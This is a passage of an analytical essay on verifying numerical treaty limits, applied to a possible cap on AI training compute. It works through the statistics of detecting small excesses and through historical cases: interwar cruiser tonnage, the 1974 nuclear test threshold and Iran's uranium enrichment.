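Suppose a false alarm is acceptable in 5 percent of months. On a bell curve, 5 percent of readings lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the alarm line goes at 1.645 × 10, or about 16.4 percent over the limit. A state that is really 4 percent over crosses the line only if the error adds another 12.4 points, or 1.24 standard deviations, which happens about 11 percent of the time.

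| False alarms per test | Alarm line for one month | Chance of catching the 4% excess in one month | Chance from the total of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.3% | 3% | 36% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 11% | 62% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 33% | 87% |

At the 20 percent rate, inspectors testing every month would accuse a compliant state about five times in two years. Annibal (1990) observes in *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy* that a false charge may lead an honest operator to question its place in a treaty it joined voluntarily, and that vouching for a cheat undermines the value of an inspectorate's assurances.

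Choosing the false-alarm rate means weighing these harms, and nobody can put reliable numbers on them. Choosing the test is easier. *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) treats the inspector and operator as players in a game. It proves that once the inspector has fixed the false-alarm rate, the best test is the one with the highest chance of detection against the operator's best evasion, whatever the payoffs are.

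### Adding up two years of readings

The last column of the table comes from adding the readings together. Over 24 months the excess adds up to 24 × 4 = 96 points. The random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of months, to √24 × 10 ≈ 49 points. The alarm line for the total is 1.645 × 49 ≈ 80.6 points. The true total is 15.4 points, or 0.31 standard deviations, above that line, so the state escapes detection only if the errors lower the measured total by more than this. That happens 38 percent of the time, so the chance of detection is 62 percent.

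Put as a monthly average, the inspectors now tolerate an excess of about 3.4 percent instead of 16.4. For n months, with Φ standing for the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point:

chance of detection = Φ(0.4 × √n − 1.645)

This reaches 50 percent after 17 months and 95 percent after 68. If the state halves its excess, the inspectors need four times as many months for the same confidence.

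Testing each month separately makes much poorer use of the same readings. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate each month, the chance of accusing an honest state at least once in 24 months is 71 percent. Annibal gives a similar figure of 60 percent for 20 tests at just under 5 percent each. If the inspectors raise the monthly threshold until the chance of any false alarm in two years is 5 percent, they have only about a 15 percent chance of detecting the 4 percent excess during that time.

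An agreement therefore has to specify what its false-alarm rate refers to. Annibal notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommended a rate of 5 percent, which could mean 5 percent of tests, 5 percent over a whole reprocessing campaign or 5 percent of campaigns.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem since around 1970. An operator might remove plutonium in small amounts over many accounting periods, which they call protracted diversion, or take a large amount in one period, which they call abrupt diversion. Their basic measure is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

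MUF = opening stock + net deliveries − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives a net 5 and then measures 104.2, its MUF is 0.8 kilograms. The discrepancy may be due to theft or an error in the scales.

Cumulative MUF is the sum of these figures over successive periods. Errors in the intermediate stocktakes cancel, because each closing stock is also the next opening stock. If the staff undercount the stock by 1 kilogram at the end of March, March shows a false loss and April an equal false gain. Only the first and last stocktakes and the deliveries contribute error to the total.

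Avenhaus asks how an operator would spread a fixed total over the periods to minimize the risk of detection. If the errors are independent, the operator would take an amount from each period in proportion to the variance of its measurement, so a period with twice the error gets four times the diversion. The best test against this evasion uses only the total over all the periods and ignores every stocktake in between. An inspector could do better only by knowing the operator's pattern in advance. In the example, where every month has the same error, the best evasion is a steady excess, and no other statistic would give more than a 62 percent chance of detecting it at the same false-alarm rate.

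A test on the total has the same 62 percent chance of detecting the diversion however the state divides its 96 points. A monthly test would almost certainly catch a state that put them all into one month, because that month would be nearly ten standard deviations over. Diverting slowly helps the state because it evades the monthly test.

If the inspectors wait for the total, they reach no verdict until the end, and the random error from early months of compliance stays in the sum. If the state complies for a year and then exceeds its declaration by 4 percent for a year, inspectors using the two-year total detect the excess 25 percent of the time, whereas they would detect it 40 percent of the time using the second year's total alone. Annibal considers this a serious weakness in a deterrent, since a diverter can easily plan around it.

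### Page's test

A method that factories use to notice when a process has drifted deals with the late start. Page's test keeps a running score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + reading − k)

The inspectors express each reading in standard deviations, subtract an allowance k and add the result to a running score, which cannot fall below 0. They raise the alarm when the score passes a limit h. Suppose k is 0.2 and four months show excesses of 6, −3, 12 and 9 percent, which are 0.6, −0.3, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations. Starting from 0, the score goes to 0.4, 0, 1.0 and then 1.7. The floor at 0 prevents a state from using low readings to offset later excesses.

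The allowance, k, determines which violations the test detects best. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* gives a rule of thumb that k should be half the shift inspectors want to catch, so a smaller k suits slower losses. Cipiti, McDaniel and Burr (2014), in *Incorporation of Page's Test in the Separation and Safeguards Performance Model*, run two versions of the test on a simulated reprocessing plant that draws up a balance every ten days. For abrupt losses they use k = 2.8 and h = 0, which raises the alarm as soon as one reading exceeds 2.8 standard deviations. For protracted losses they use k = 0.5 and h = 3.8. They aim for false-alarm probabilities below 1 and 4 percent respectively, to keep the total within the customary 5 percent. Before applying either version, they transform the balances to remove the correlation between consecutive periods that share a stocktake.

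Small shifts still take a long time to find. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, false alarms come about 465 periods apart on average, and a lasting shift of one standard deviation takes about 10 periods to catch, according to the software company SigmaXL. The excess in the example is only 0.4 standard deviations. If the inspectors set k to 0.2 and raise h to about 8.2 to keep false alarms equally rare, a standard approximation gives an average detection time of about 34 months. The inspectors lose some power against a state that cheats steadily from the first month, but they can catch cheating that starts late and may get an early alarm.

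Researchers once disagreed about whether frequent testing was worth this loss. Annibal cites Jones, who found that well-designed frequent accounting was only marginally worse at detecting a protracted loss in the worst case and was likely to raise the alarm much earlier.

At large plants neither approach has worked well. Frey, Bakel and colleagues report in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring* that even the most optimistic of the frequent methods in use has a low probability of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount of interest to the IAEA, at plants such as Rokkasho in Japan. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* recounts that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that the agency could not meet its detection goals at such plants. The same percentage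 error amounts to more plutonium at a larger plant. A plant that handled 8,000 kilograms a year and measured them to within 1 percent could be off by 80 kilograms, ten times the amount of interest.

### Judging conduct over a review period

The tests above concern what inspectors can infer. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, examines whether judging a person's record over a long period gives them a reason to behave well. In his model, an employer sees whether each period's work succeeded but never how much effort the worker made. Under what he calls a review strategy, the employer pays the agreed wage for a fixed number of periods, R, and then counts the successes. If the count falls short of the average expected from honest effort by more than a margin B, the two sides stop cooperating for a set number of periods before starting a new review. Otherwise,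 a new review begins immediately.

Radner lets the margin B grow with the number of periods R in the review, faster than √R but more slowly than R. Suppose B = R^0.75. With 16 periods, the margin is 8 successes, half the maximum possible, and an honest worker fails at most 6.25 percent of the time. With 10,000 periods, the margin is 1,000, a tenth of the maximum, and an honest worker fails at most 0.25 percent of the time. A longer review therefore reduces both unjust penalties and the share of shirking tolerated, which adjusting the alarm line in a single period cannot do.

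But evidence takes time to accumulate, and Radner points out that a later punishment deters less the more the worker discounts the future. His result that both sides can get close to the best outcome holds only if both are patient enough. A government that expects its next few training runs to decide a contest with a rival is unlikely to be that patient, and a two-year review would do little to restrain it.

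A fixed review date also distorts behaviour as the date approaches. A worker who has already met the quota can slack off, and one who can no longer reach it has no reason to keep trying. Similarly, a state under a yearly compute allowance might use up any remaining margin at the end of the year, or keep training once it was certain to exceed the limit. For the worker who has fallen behind, Radner suggests lengthening the penalty as the shortfall grows, which resembles the graduated penalties that suit a cap.

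An inspectorate may gain little extra deterrence by keeping its readings private until the end of a review. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) compare incentives based on privately observed signals with those based on public ones. They find that the gains from privacy are "small" under a condition on how well the signals identify who did what, even when the party holding the evidence can commit to a policy in advance.

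### Errors that do not average out

Radner's analysis assumes that the random influences are independent from one period to the next. He says it would not hold in general if the worker learned at the start of a circumstance that affected the payoffs in every period. A meter with a constant error that the inspected state knows about is close to that case.

Suppose the readings in the example have the same random error as before, plus a calibration error that stays constant for the whole two years. The inspectors know only that calibration errors of this type have a standard deviation of 3 percent. Over 24 months, the total random error still has a standard deviation of 49 points, and the total calibration error has one of 24 × 3 = 72 points. The combined standard deviation is √(49² + 72²) ≈ 87 points. The alarm line therefore rises to 143 points, and the chance of detection falls from 62 percent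 to 29 percent. More months of readings help only a little, because the total calibration error grows as fast as the total excess. Even an endless series of readings would not raise the chance of detection above 38 percent.

If a meter read 3 percent high and inspectors overlooked this constant error, the original line of 80.6 points would give a compliant state a 43 percent chance of being falsely accused. American estimates of the size of Soviet nuclear tests suffered from a lasting error of this sort.

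Comparing instruments that work in different ways can reduce the problem. At the Dounreay reprocessing plant in Scotland, staff had four ways to calculate how much heavy metal left a measuring tank and used only the most precise. Annibal combines all available measurements, weighted by accuracy, and argues that this makes the estimate less sensitive to bias in any one instrument.

### What inspectors could meter in a data centre

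For a monthly reading, inspectors could count chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the time they run), measure the electricity the chips draw or the data traffic between them, or read counters built into the chips.

None of these is a direct count of training compute. A developer that declares 40 percent of peak speed and achieves 44 has done 10 percent more computation than declared in the same number of chip-hours. Electricity use rises with chip activity, but the monthly bill does not show whether the chips were training a model or answering users. Inspectors can check a nuclear plant's accounts by weighing its closing stock of plutonium, but computer operations leave nothing behind to recount. The nearest substitute is to rerun part of a declared job and see whether it gives the declared result.

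Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a combination of cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and such reruns would be enough to prevent violations in declared facilities. They are confident partly because a facility can be shut down if doubts remain, which doesn't require precise metering. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious about the present, judging that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. They call for combining tools because each one is imperfect. Neither judgement includes an error rate that could replace the assumed 10 percent.

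### A prohibited run within a single month

Small thefts of plutonium can add up to enough for a weapon, so the total is the right thing to measure. Excess compute adds up in this way only if it goes into the same model. Twenty-four separate models, each trained with slightly too much compute, do not combine into one very capable system. Whether they should still be counted together legally depends on how a treaty defines a training run.

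One month's hidden excess can also be enough for a complete prohibited training run. Suppose a data centre's declared work would keep 10,000 H100s busy all month. An extra 4 percent is the output of 400 more chips, which at the speed Scher and colleagues assume would perform about 1.03 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, just over the draft treaty's cap. With the errors in the example, inspectors have an 11 percent chance of noticing the run that month. If the state repeats it every month, inspectors tracking the cumulative total need 17 months to reach an even chance of detecting the excess. By then the state has 17 prohibited models and may have copied all of them.

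Metering smaller units would help more than waiting. Nuclear accountants divide a plant into areas and balance each one separately, and inspectors could do the same with ten halls of 1,000 chips. If all 400 extra chips' worth of work were done in one hall, its reading would be 40 percent too high. Even if the inspectors set a stricter threshold in each hall to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent, they would catch the run in its first month about 92 percent of the time. If the state instead spread the work evenly, every hall would again be only 4 percent over. Adding the ten readings would then give a 35 percent chance of detection, provided that the halls' meters did not share an error.

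## Earlier numerical limits between states

States have set numerical limits on one another's warships, nuclear explosions and enriched uranium. Japan and Italy built cruisers heavier than the naval treaties allowed and reported them as legal. The United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a limit on nuclear tests, largely because of a long-standing error in its own measurements. Iran openly exceeded its enrichment limits in steps for six years before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

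### Cruisers under the naval treaties

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to avoid a costly race in battleships. They capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. A navy could build as many other warships as it liked, but under the text in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), none could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns of more than 8 inches in calibre.

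Few cruisers had been close to 10,000 tons before the limit was set. Within a few years, all five navies were building cruisers to the limit, at about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because a smaller ship would probably lose a fight against one that size. This threshold-hugging was lawful, and it started a new race in cruisers, whose numbers the drafters had not limited.

In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan capped their total cruiser tonnage as well, with separate totals for ships with heavy and light guns. Japan then planned its new cruisers to fit its remaining allowance, which Navypedia, a reference site on warships, puts at 50,955 tons up to 1936. The Naval Staff decided on four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, a total of 50,900 tons, which left 55 tons unused.

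Japan also designed ships to fall outside the treaty categories. The 1922 definition of an aircraft carrier covered only ships above 10,000 tons, so Japan planned a carrier of about 8,000 tons, the *Ryujo*, that would not count towards any total. The London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also covers carriers of 10,000 tons or less. But it exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons, and Japan crowded guns and torpedoes onto boats designed to stay under that limit. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934.

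Some cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. Japan designed its Myoko class right at the limit, then added heavier torpedo mountings and more living quarters during construction. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the naval staff knew that these additions broke the treaty. The first ship of the class to enter service, the *Nachi*, displaced about 11,250 tons, 12.5 percent over the limit, but Japan reported the design as compliant. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* gives 11,683 tons for Italy's *Gorizia*, almost 17 percent over.

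Japan declared the four cruisers of its later Mogami class at 8,500 tons each, although the design called for 9,500. At 9,500 tons, each ship would have been within the 10,000-ton limit, but the four together would have used 4,000 tons more of Japan's total allowance than it declared.

#### What counted as a ton

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and so changes with its load. Before 1922 each navy stated displacement in its own way, so a limit in tons needed an agreed standard (Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, 2018). The drafters chose the weight of a ship fully manned and ready for sea, with ammunition, food and stores, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). Because fuel did not count towards the limit, a navy with an ocean to cross did not have to give up guns or armour to carry it.

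The definition did not settle every argument. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into aircraft carriers under a special limit of 33,000 tons each. The finished ships displaced about 36,000 tons each. To justify the excess, the American navy relied on a clause that let the parties add up to 3,000 tons to existing capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for protection against air and submarine attack. It was doubtful whether the clause covered carriers still under construction, but the navy continued to list both ships at 33,000 tons.

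The 1922 treaty gave nobody a right to inspect ships. It required the parties to tell one another the displacement of new capital ships and carriers, but not of cruisers. The London treaty extended this requirement to cruisers, but each navy still had to trust the figure the building country reported. An outsider could estimate a ship's weight from its length, breadth and how deep it sat in the water. But by a rough calculation, the *Nachi*'s extra 1,250 tons would have lowered the ship by only about half a metre, and its captain could have hidden that by carrying less fuel.

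#### What other navies knew

In 1935 naval intelligence officers told the Royal Navy's Director of Naval Construction the declared weight of the Mogami class, and he replied that the Japanese "must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying". Both explanations were partly right, since the ships were overweight but also unstable, with cracks in their welds. The Japanese navy fitted bulges to the hulls to steady them, which brought their displacement to 11,200 tons.

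In 1938 a New Zealand newspaper, archived in Papers Past, cited the *New York Times* as reporting that American and British experts had long thought Japan was putting too much armament on its slender hulls. The British had better evidence about Italy, because the *Gorizia* docked for repairs in 1936 at Gibraltar, a British base, where the Royal Navy could establish that it was well over the limit.

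Neither discovery seems to have led to a formal charge. Britain and the United States responded to the Mogami class by building large light cruisers of their own within the treaty limits. The American ships carried fifteen guns each, like the Japanese ones. While rivals exceeded the 1922 limit, the first American cruiser built to it, the *Pensacola*, had come out below it, at about 9,100 tons, because its designers had been so careful to save weight.

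The United States had little to threaten Japan with in the negotiations of 1935 and 1936. The American fleet was below its treaty limits, and public opinion had encouraged American leaders to overlook this, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968). Washington therefore could not credibly threaten a new building race.

Japan had already given notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the Washington and London limits lapsed at the end of 1936. According to the American study, Japan withdrew because its leaders believed, probably correctly, that the limits might get in the way of their desire for empire. So the overweight cruisers did not provoke serious retaliation or end the system, but they left Japan well placed once it was free of the rules. From 1939 it replaced the fifteen light guns on each Mogami-class ship with ten 8-inch guns.

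### Nuclear tests of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a Russian account, the negotiators finished the text in about three weeks but left the yield limit blank. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the number in Moscow just before signing. The Soviet defence and nuclear weapons ministries had wanted to allow one or two explosions of more than a megaton and several of 500 kilotons.

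The limit was arbitrary in Altman's terms, since nothing about an explosion changes at 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each announced separately in 1976 that it would observe the limit.

#### An allowance for honest mistakes

Weapons designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a test meant to be legal may exceed the limit. The US and Soviet governments therefore agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, according to the text reproduced by FAS. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The US State Department's historical records include an instruction for Ambassador Walter Stoessel to go over these points again with the Soviets before the American ratification hearings.

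Neither government said how large a "slight" breach could be. Suppose, for illustration, that yields scatter around the intended value with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and that a country carries out ten tests a year close to the limit. If it aims at 150 kilotons, about five of the ten will exceed the limit. To average only one breach a year, it has to aim at about 133 kilotons. An honest country that wants to stay within the allowance must therefore leave a margin, as the designers of the *Pensacola* did.

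The allowance covered only the testing country's own error. The other side had to estimate the yield from thousands of kilometres away, and its error could be far larger.

#### From magnitude to yield

American seismologists measured the magnitude of the shock waves from each Soviet test and converted it into a yield. For large explosions in hard rock, the relationship is roughly:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

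The value of a depends on the test site. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry hosted on exl.pages.dev, lists the rock's density, its water content and the depth of the water table among the reasons. Deeper geology also matters. The rock far beneath the American test site in Nevada is relatively hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same explosion registers a higher magnitude there.

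Seismologists later put a at about 4.45 for the Kazakh site, which gives a legal test of 150 kilotons a magnitude of about 6.08. Suppose the right value for Nevada is 0.35 lower. An analyst who applied the Nevada value to the Kazakh test would then calculate:

(6.08 − 4.10) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.64, and 10^2.64 ≈ 440 kilotons

A small mistake in *a* thus makes a legal test seem nearly three times too large. The mistake is constant, so it does not average out over many tests. It is also hard to notice because it is in the conversion, while the magnitude itself may be quite accurate.

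#### The American charges

In 1977 the US government began correcting for the difference between the sites, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the evidence was ambiguous but that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. It repeated the charge in later years.

*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, says a revised American method cut estimates of Soviet test yields in half. Within a year, it says, the Soviet Union had nearly doubled the yields of its tests and again appeared to be in violation. It also accuses the Carter administration of withholding facts about large tests.

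The doubling could have happened without a violation, though it would have looked damning to anyone who trusted the new estimates. Halving the estimates corresponds to raising the value of a by a little over 0.2. If the true difference between the sites was 0.35, the revised method would still have given an estimate of about 220 kilotons for a test of 150. Soviet tests could therefore have doubled in size and only reached the legal limit, while producing the same pattern of estimates as clear violations.

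The Reagan administration refused to seek ratification until the Soviet Union accepted better verification. A formal finding of a violation could have led to demands or countermeasures. Calling a violation only "likely" made it easier to back down if the estimates turned out to be wrong.

#### The joint measurements of 1988

In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests on site, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. The Americans used a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave moves outward through the rock, it crushes and shortens the cable, and electronic equipment measures the remaining length many thousands of times a second. A larger explosion drives the shock wave faster, so scientists can calculate the yield without relying on distant seismometers.

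Both sides also recorded the explosions seismically. The Americans could check the value of *a* directly with the Kazakh test, because they had a yield measured close to the bomb and a magnitude measured far away. The results supported the seismologists who had argued for a larger correction. The experiment could not remeasure individual older tests, but it removed most of the case for large Soviet violations. A few small overshoots can't be ruled out, because no instrument was accurate enough to tell 150 kilotons from 160.

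The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990. According to the Arms Control Association, the rules provide for on-site inspection, seismic monitoring and yield measurements of the kind tried in 1988. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. The treaty entered into force on 11 December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

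The United States designed the W88 missile warhead while observing the 150-kiloton limit on tests, although the warhead's yield is usually given as 475 kilotons. Its designers tested at lower yields and calculated how it would perform at full yield. Developers under a compute cap could similarly try out methods in small training runs, though a large trained model would still require a large run.

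### Iran's enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent.

In Iran's case, the first limit came from its rival Israel. In September 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough medium-enriched uranium for one weapon. Analysts took that amount to be roughly 240 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process.

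Iran kept producing that material but converted much of it into oxide for reactor fuel. By November 2013, according to the IAEA, it had made about 410 kilograms and held only 196 kilograms as gas. Iran's total production was far over the line, but its stock of gas never reached it. Technicians could have turned the oxide back into gas, but this would have taken time and inspectors would probably have noticed.

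Iran's stock therefore stayed within Israel's red line, although the UN Security Council had been demanding since 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Israel did not attack. In November 2013 Iran agreed with six powers to stop enriching uranium to 20 percent and to dilute or convert its existing stock of that material.

#### The steps from 2019

A fuller agreement followed in 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium, the amount in 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, in return for relief from sanctions. In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then announced that it would abandon them in stages unless the European signatories made up for its losses.

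| Date | Iran's step | Amounts of uranium in IAEA reports | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Exceeds the 202.8 kg limit | 205 kg, an excess of 1 percent | European governments urge Iran to go back |
| 8 July 2019 | Enriches to 4.5 percent | 372 kg in total by November | The IAEA's board meets but imposes nothing |
| 5 January 2020 | Drops its remaining operational limits | 1,021 kg in total by February | Britain, France and Germany start the deal's dispute procedure but do not restore sanctions |
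| 4 January 2021 | Enriches to 20 percent | 17.6 kg at this level by February | European protests, then talks on reviving the deal from April |
| 17 April 2021 | Enriches to 60 percent | 2.4 kg at this level by May | The talks continue and stall in 2022 |

The enrichment percentages are a poor guide to the size of each step, because most of the work comes early. Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent has already received 64 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, by the standard formula and assuming the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. That share rises to 69 percent at 4.5 percent enrichment, 90 percent at 20 percent, and 98 percent at 60 percent. The move to 20 percent was therefore the largest of the three increases, even though the later move to 60 percent added more percentage points of enrichment.

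Iran kept expanding its enrichment programme despite covert attacks. Its parliament passed the law requiring enrichment to 20 percent just after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, in November 2020. Iran moved to 60 percent within days of an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant. It blamed Israel for both attacks. Since Iran had already been expanding its programme, nobody can tell how much it would have done anyway, but the attacks clearly gave it a reason to announce the next step.

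#### The strikes and the restored sanctions

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew slowly at first and then much faster, from 182 kilograms in late October 2024 to about 409 in May 2025. On 31 May Netanyahu called on other countries to "act now to stop Iran" (Fortune, 2025). In June the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the growing stockpile and unresolved questions about the programme remained serious issues (UN News, 2025). The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*).

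Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. By then, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Grossi estimated that this was enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, European governments restored UN sanctions that September because Iran had not entered direct talks with Washington, resumed full cooperation with inspectors or accounted for this uranium.

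Iran declared the 2015 agreement over in October, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reports that the IAEA's board demanded information about the stockpile in November, and that Iran formally cancelled an arrangement to resume inspections at the bombed sites.

By the following February, the agency could give no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Destroying the nuclear programme was among the main aims that Trump and Netanyahu stated (Al-Monitor, 2026).

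Fighting eased with a ceasefire in April. A memorandum in June would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for sanctions waivers, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the deal soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz.

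In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls action by the council unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the board's decision and can veto any council action.

When the agency reported on 13 November, it still could not locate the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Together these amounts are about 45 times the 2015 limit. Inspectors also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the first Israeli strikes.

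Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argues that the UN's nuclear watchdog cannot demand to inspect sites while refusing to condemn attacks on them (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). In early December, the American secretary of state saw no current need for more military action and was relying on a naval blockade and sanctions, according to World Israel News' *Rubio* (2026).

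### Hidden breaches, false alarms and open steps

| Conduct | Excess | Status | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers built up to 10,000 tons | None | Lawful | Caps on total cruiser tonnage in 1930 |
| Overweight Japanese and Italian cruisers | About 12 to 17 percent | Deliberate or tolerated, and concealed | Suspicion, but apparently no formal charge |
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | About 9 percent | Disputed reading of a clause | Nothing of consequence |
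| Soviet tests near 150 kilotons | No large excess shown | Mostly an American measurement error | Accusations, delayed ratification, joint measurements |
| Iran's 20 percent stock, 2012–13 | Below Israel's line | Within the line, contrary to UN demands | Interim agreement |
| Iran's steps from 2019 | 1 percent at first, about 45-fold by 2025 | Deliberate and open, with a disputed justification | Years of protest and talks, then force |

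Iran defended the steps it took from 2019 as a permitted response to the American withdrawal, but the European signatories rejected that argument. Few of these cases fit the simple pattern in which a rival hides a small excess, gets away with it and then takes more. The overweight cruisers come closest, but Japan and Italy gained most of their advantage when they designed each class, rather than by adding a few percent at a time.

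Iran took repeated steps, but unlike a state using salami tactics, it wanted other governments to notice them. It announced the dates and let inspectors measure the results, because it hoped to use the steps to win relief from sanctions. Still, the stockpile grew much as it would have under salami tactics. The first excess, of 2.2 kilograms, would hardly have justified bombing Iran, and each later step started from a level that other governments had already failed to reverse.

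Israel had threatened Iran's programme for years before it attacked in June 2025. By then attacking had become less risky, because Israel had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon and had damaged Iranian air defences in 2024. The attack therefore does not show that Israel simply lost patience. A rival's losses from retaliating, one of Maass's five conditions, can fall while the steps stay the same size. Israel was also not a party to the 2015 agreement, and a state that breaks a compute cap may likewise face a response from a country that never agreed to the cap.

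Bombing Iran's nuclear sites also made its programme harder to measure. IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. Since then they have seen none of the bombed sites and have lost track of the uranium that was part of the reason for the strikes. Bombing can destroy centrifuges and delay a programme, but the governments that use it may afterwards know less about how close the programme is to a weapon. The loss of information could be worse under a compute cap, because a state could copy a model's parameters to another site far more easily than it could move several hundred kilograms of uranium hexafluoride.

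The American charges under the test ban were a false alarm that helped delay ratification for years. Better statistics could not have resolved them, because the seismologists needed a calibration at the Soviet site. Parties to a compute cap could do a similar calibration before the limit takes effect, with each side running a training job of known size while the other measures it with the instruments the treaty would rely on. This would reveal any error common to all readings before it led to an accusation.

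The written allowance for slight breaches is harder to recommend. It spared both governments a crisis over a single test that accidentally exceeded the limit, but it left them free to disagree about what "slight" meant. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a training run can be stopped when it reaches the limit, so a cap on compute would need a smaller allowance for prediction error.

### Why three cases prove little

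These cases are well known because someone found the excess, made an accusation or went to war. The record omits cheating that nobody discovered and many limits that governments quietly obeyed, so no one can calculate from these cases how often small violations succeed. Altman and Miller's wider search for repeated seizures of land covers a whole category of events, but a border is much easier to watch than a ship's displacement or a training run.

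Historians know the weights of Japan's overweight cruisers to within a few hundred tons largely because Japan lost the war and its designers and documents became available. If Japan had stayed in the treaties and kept its files closed, reference books might still list the Myoko class as compliant. Anyone who exceeded a compute cap without being caught would also have strong reason to keep their training records closed.

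In all three cases, the effects of the small steps are hard to separate from other causes. Japan wanted an empire, the superpowers were rivals for reasons largely unrelated to test yields, and the United States had left the 2015 agreement before Iran exceeded its limits. The 1968 American study warns that the arms agreements between the world wars can supply a precedent "for nearly any sophisticated argument one chooses to advance". Advocates of early punishment can likewise cite Iran's growing stockpile, while advocates of restraint can cite the Soviet tests.

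The limits also applied to physical things that inspectors could in principle weigh or measure, and governments controlled nearly all of them. By contrast, private companies carry out most large AI training. A firm near a threshold considers profit, paperwork and the risk of a fine, so it may behave differently from a navy or a nuclear ministry.

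## Data on how firms behave near numerical thresholds

Tax offices and merger authorities keep records on thousands or millions of people and companies, so economists can measure threshold-hugging instead of inferring it from a few famous cases. Economists look for bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold.

### How economists detect bunching

A crowd just below a threshold proves little by itself, because many cases might fall there anyway. Economists therefore estimate how many there would have been without the threshold and compare that with the actual count. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, did this with about a million Pakistani income tax returns a year. (They published the final version in 2013 as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*.)

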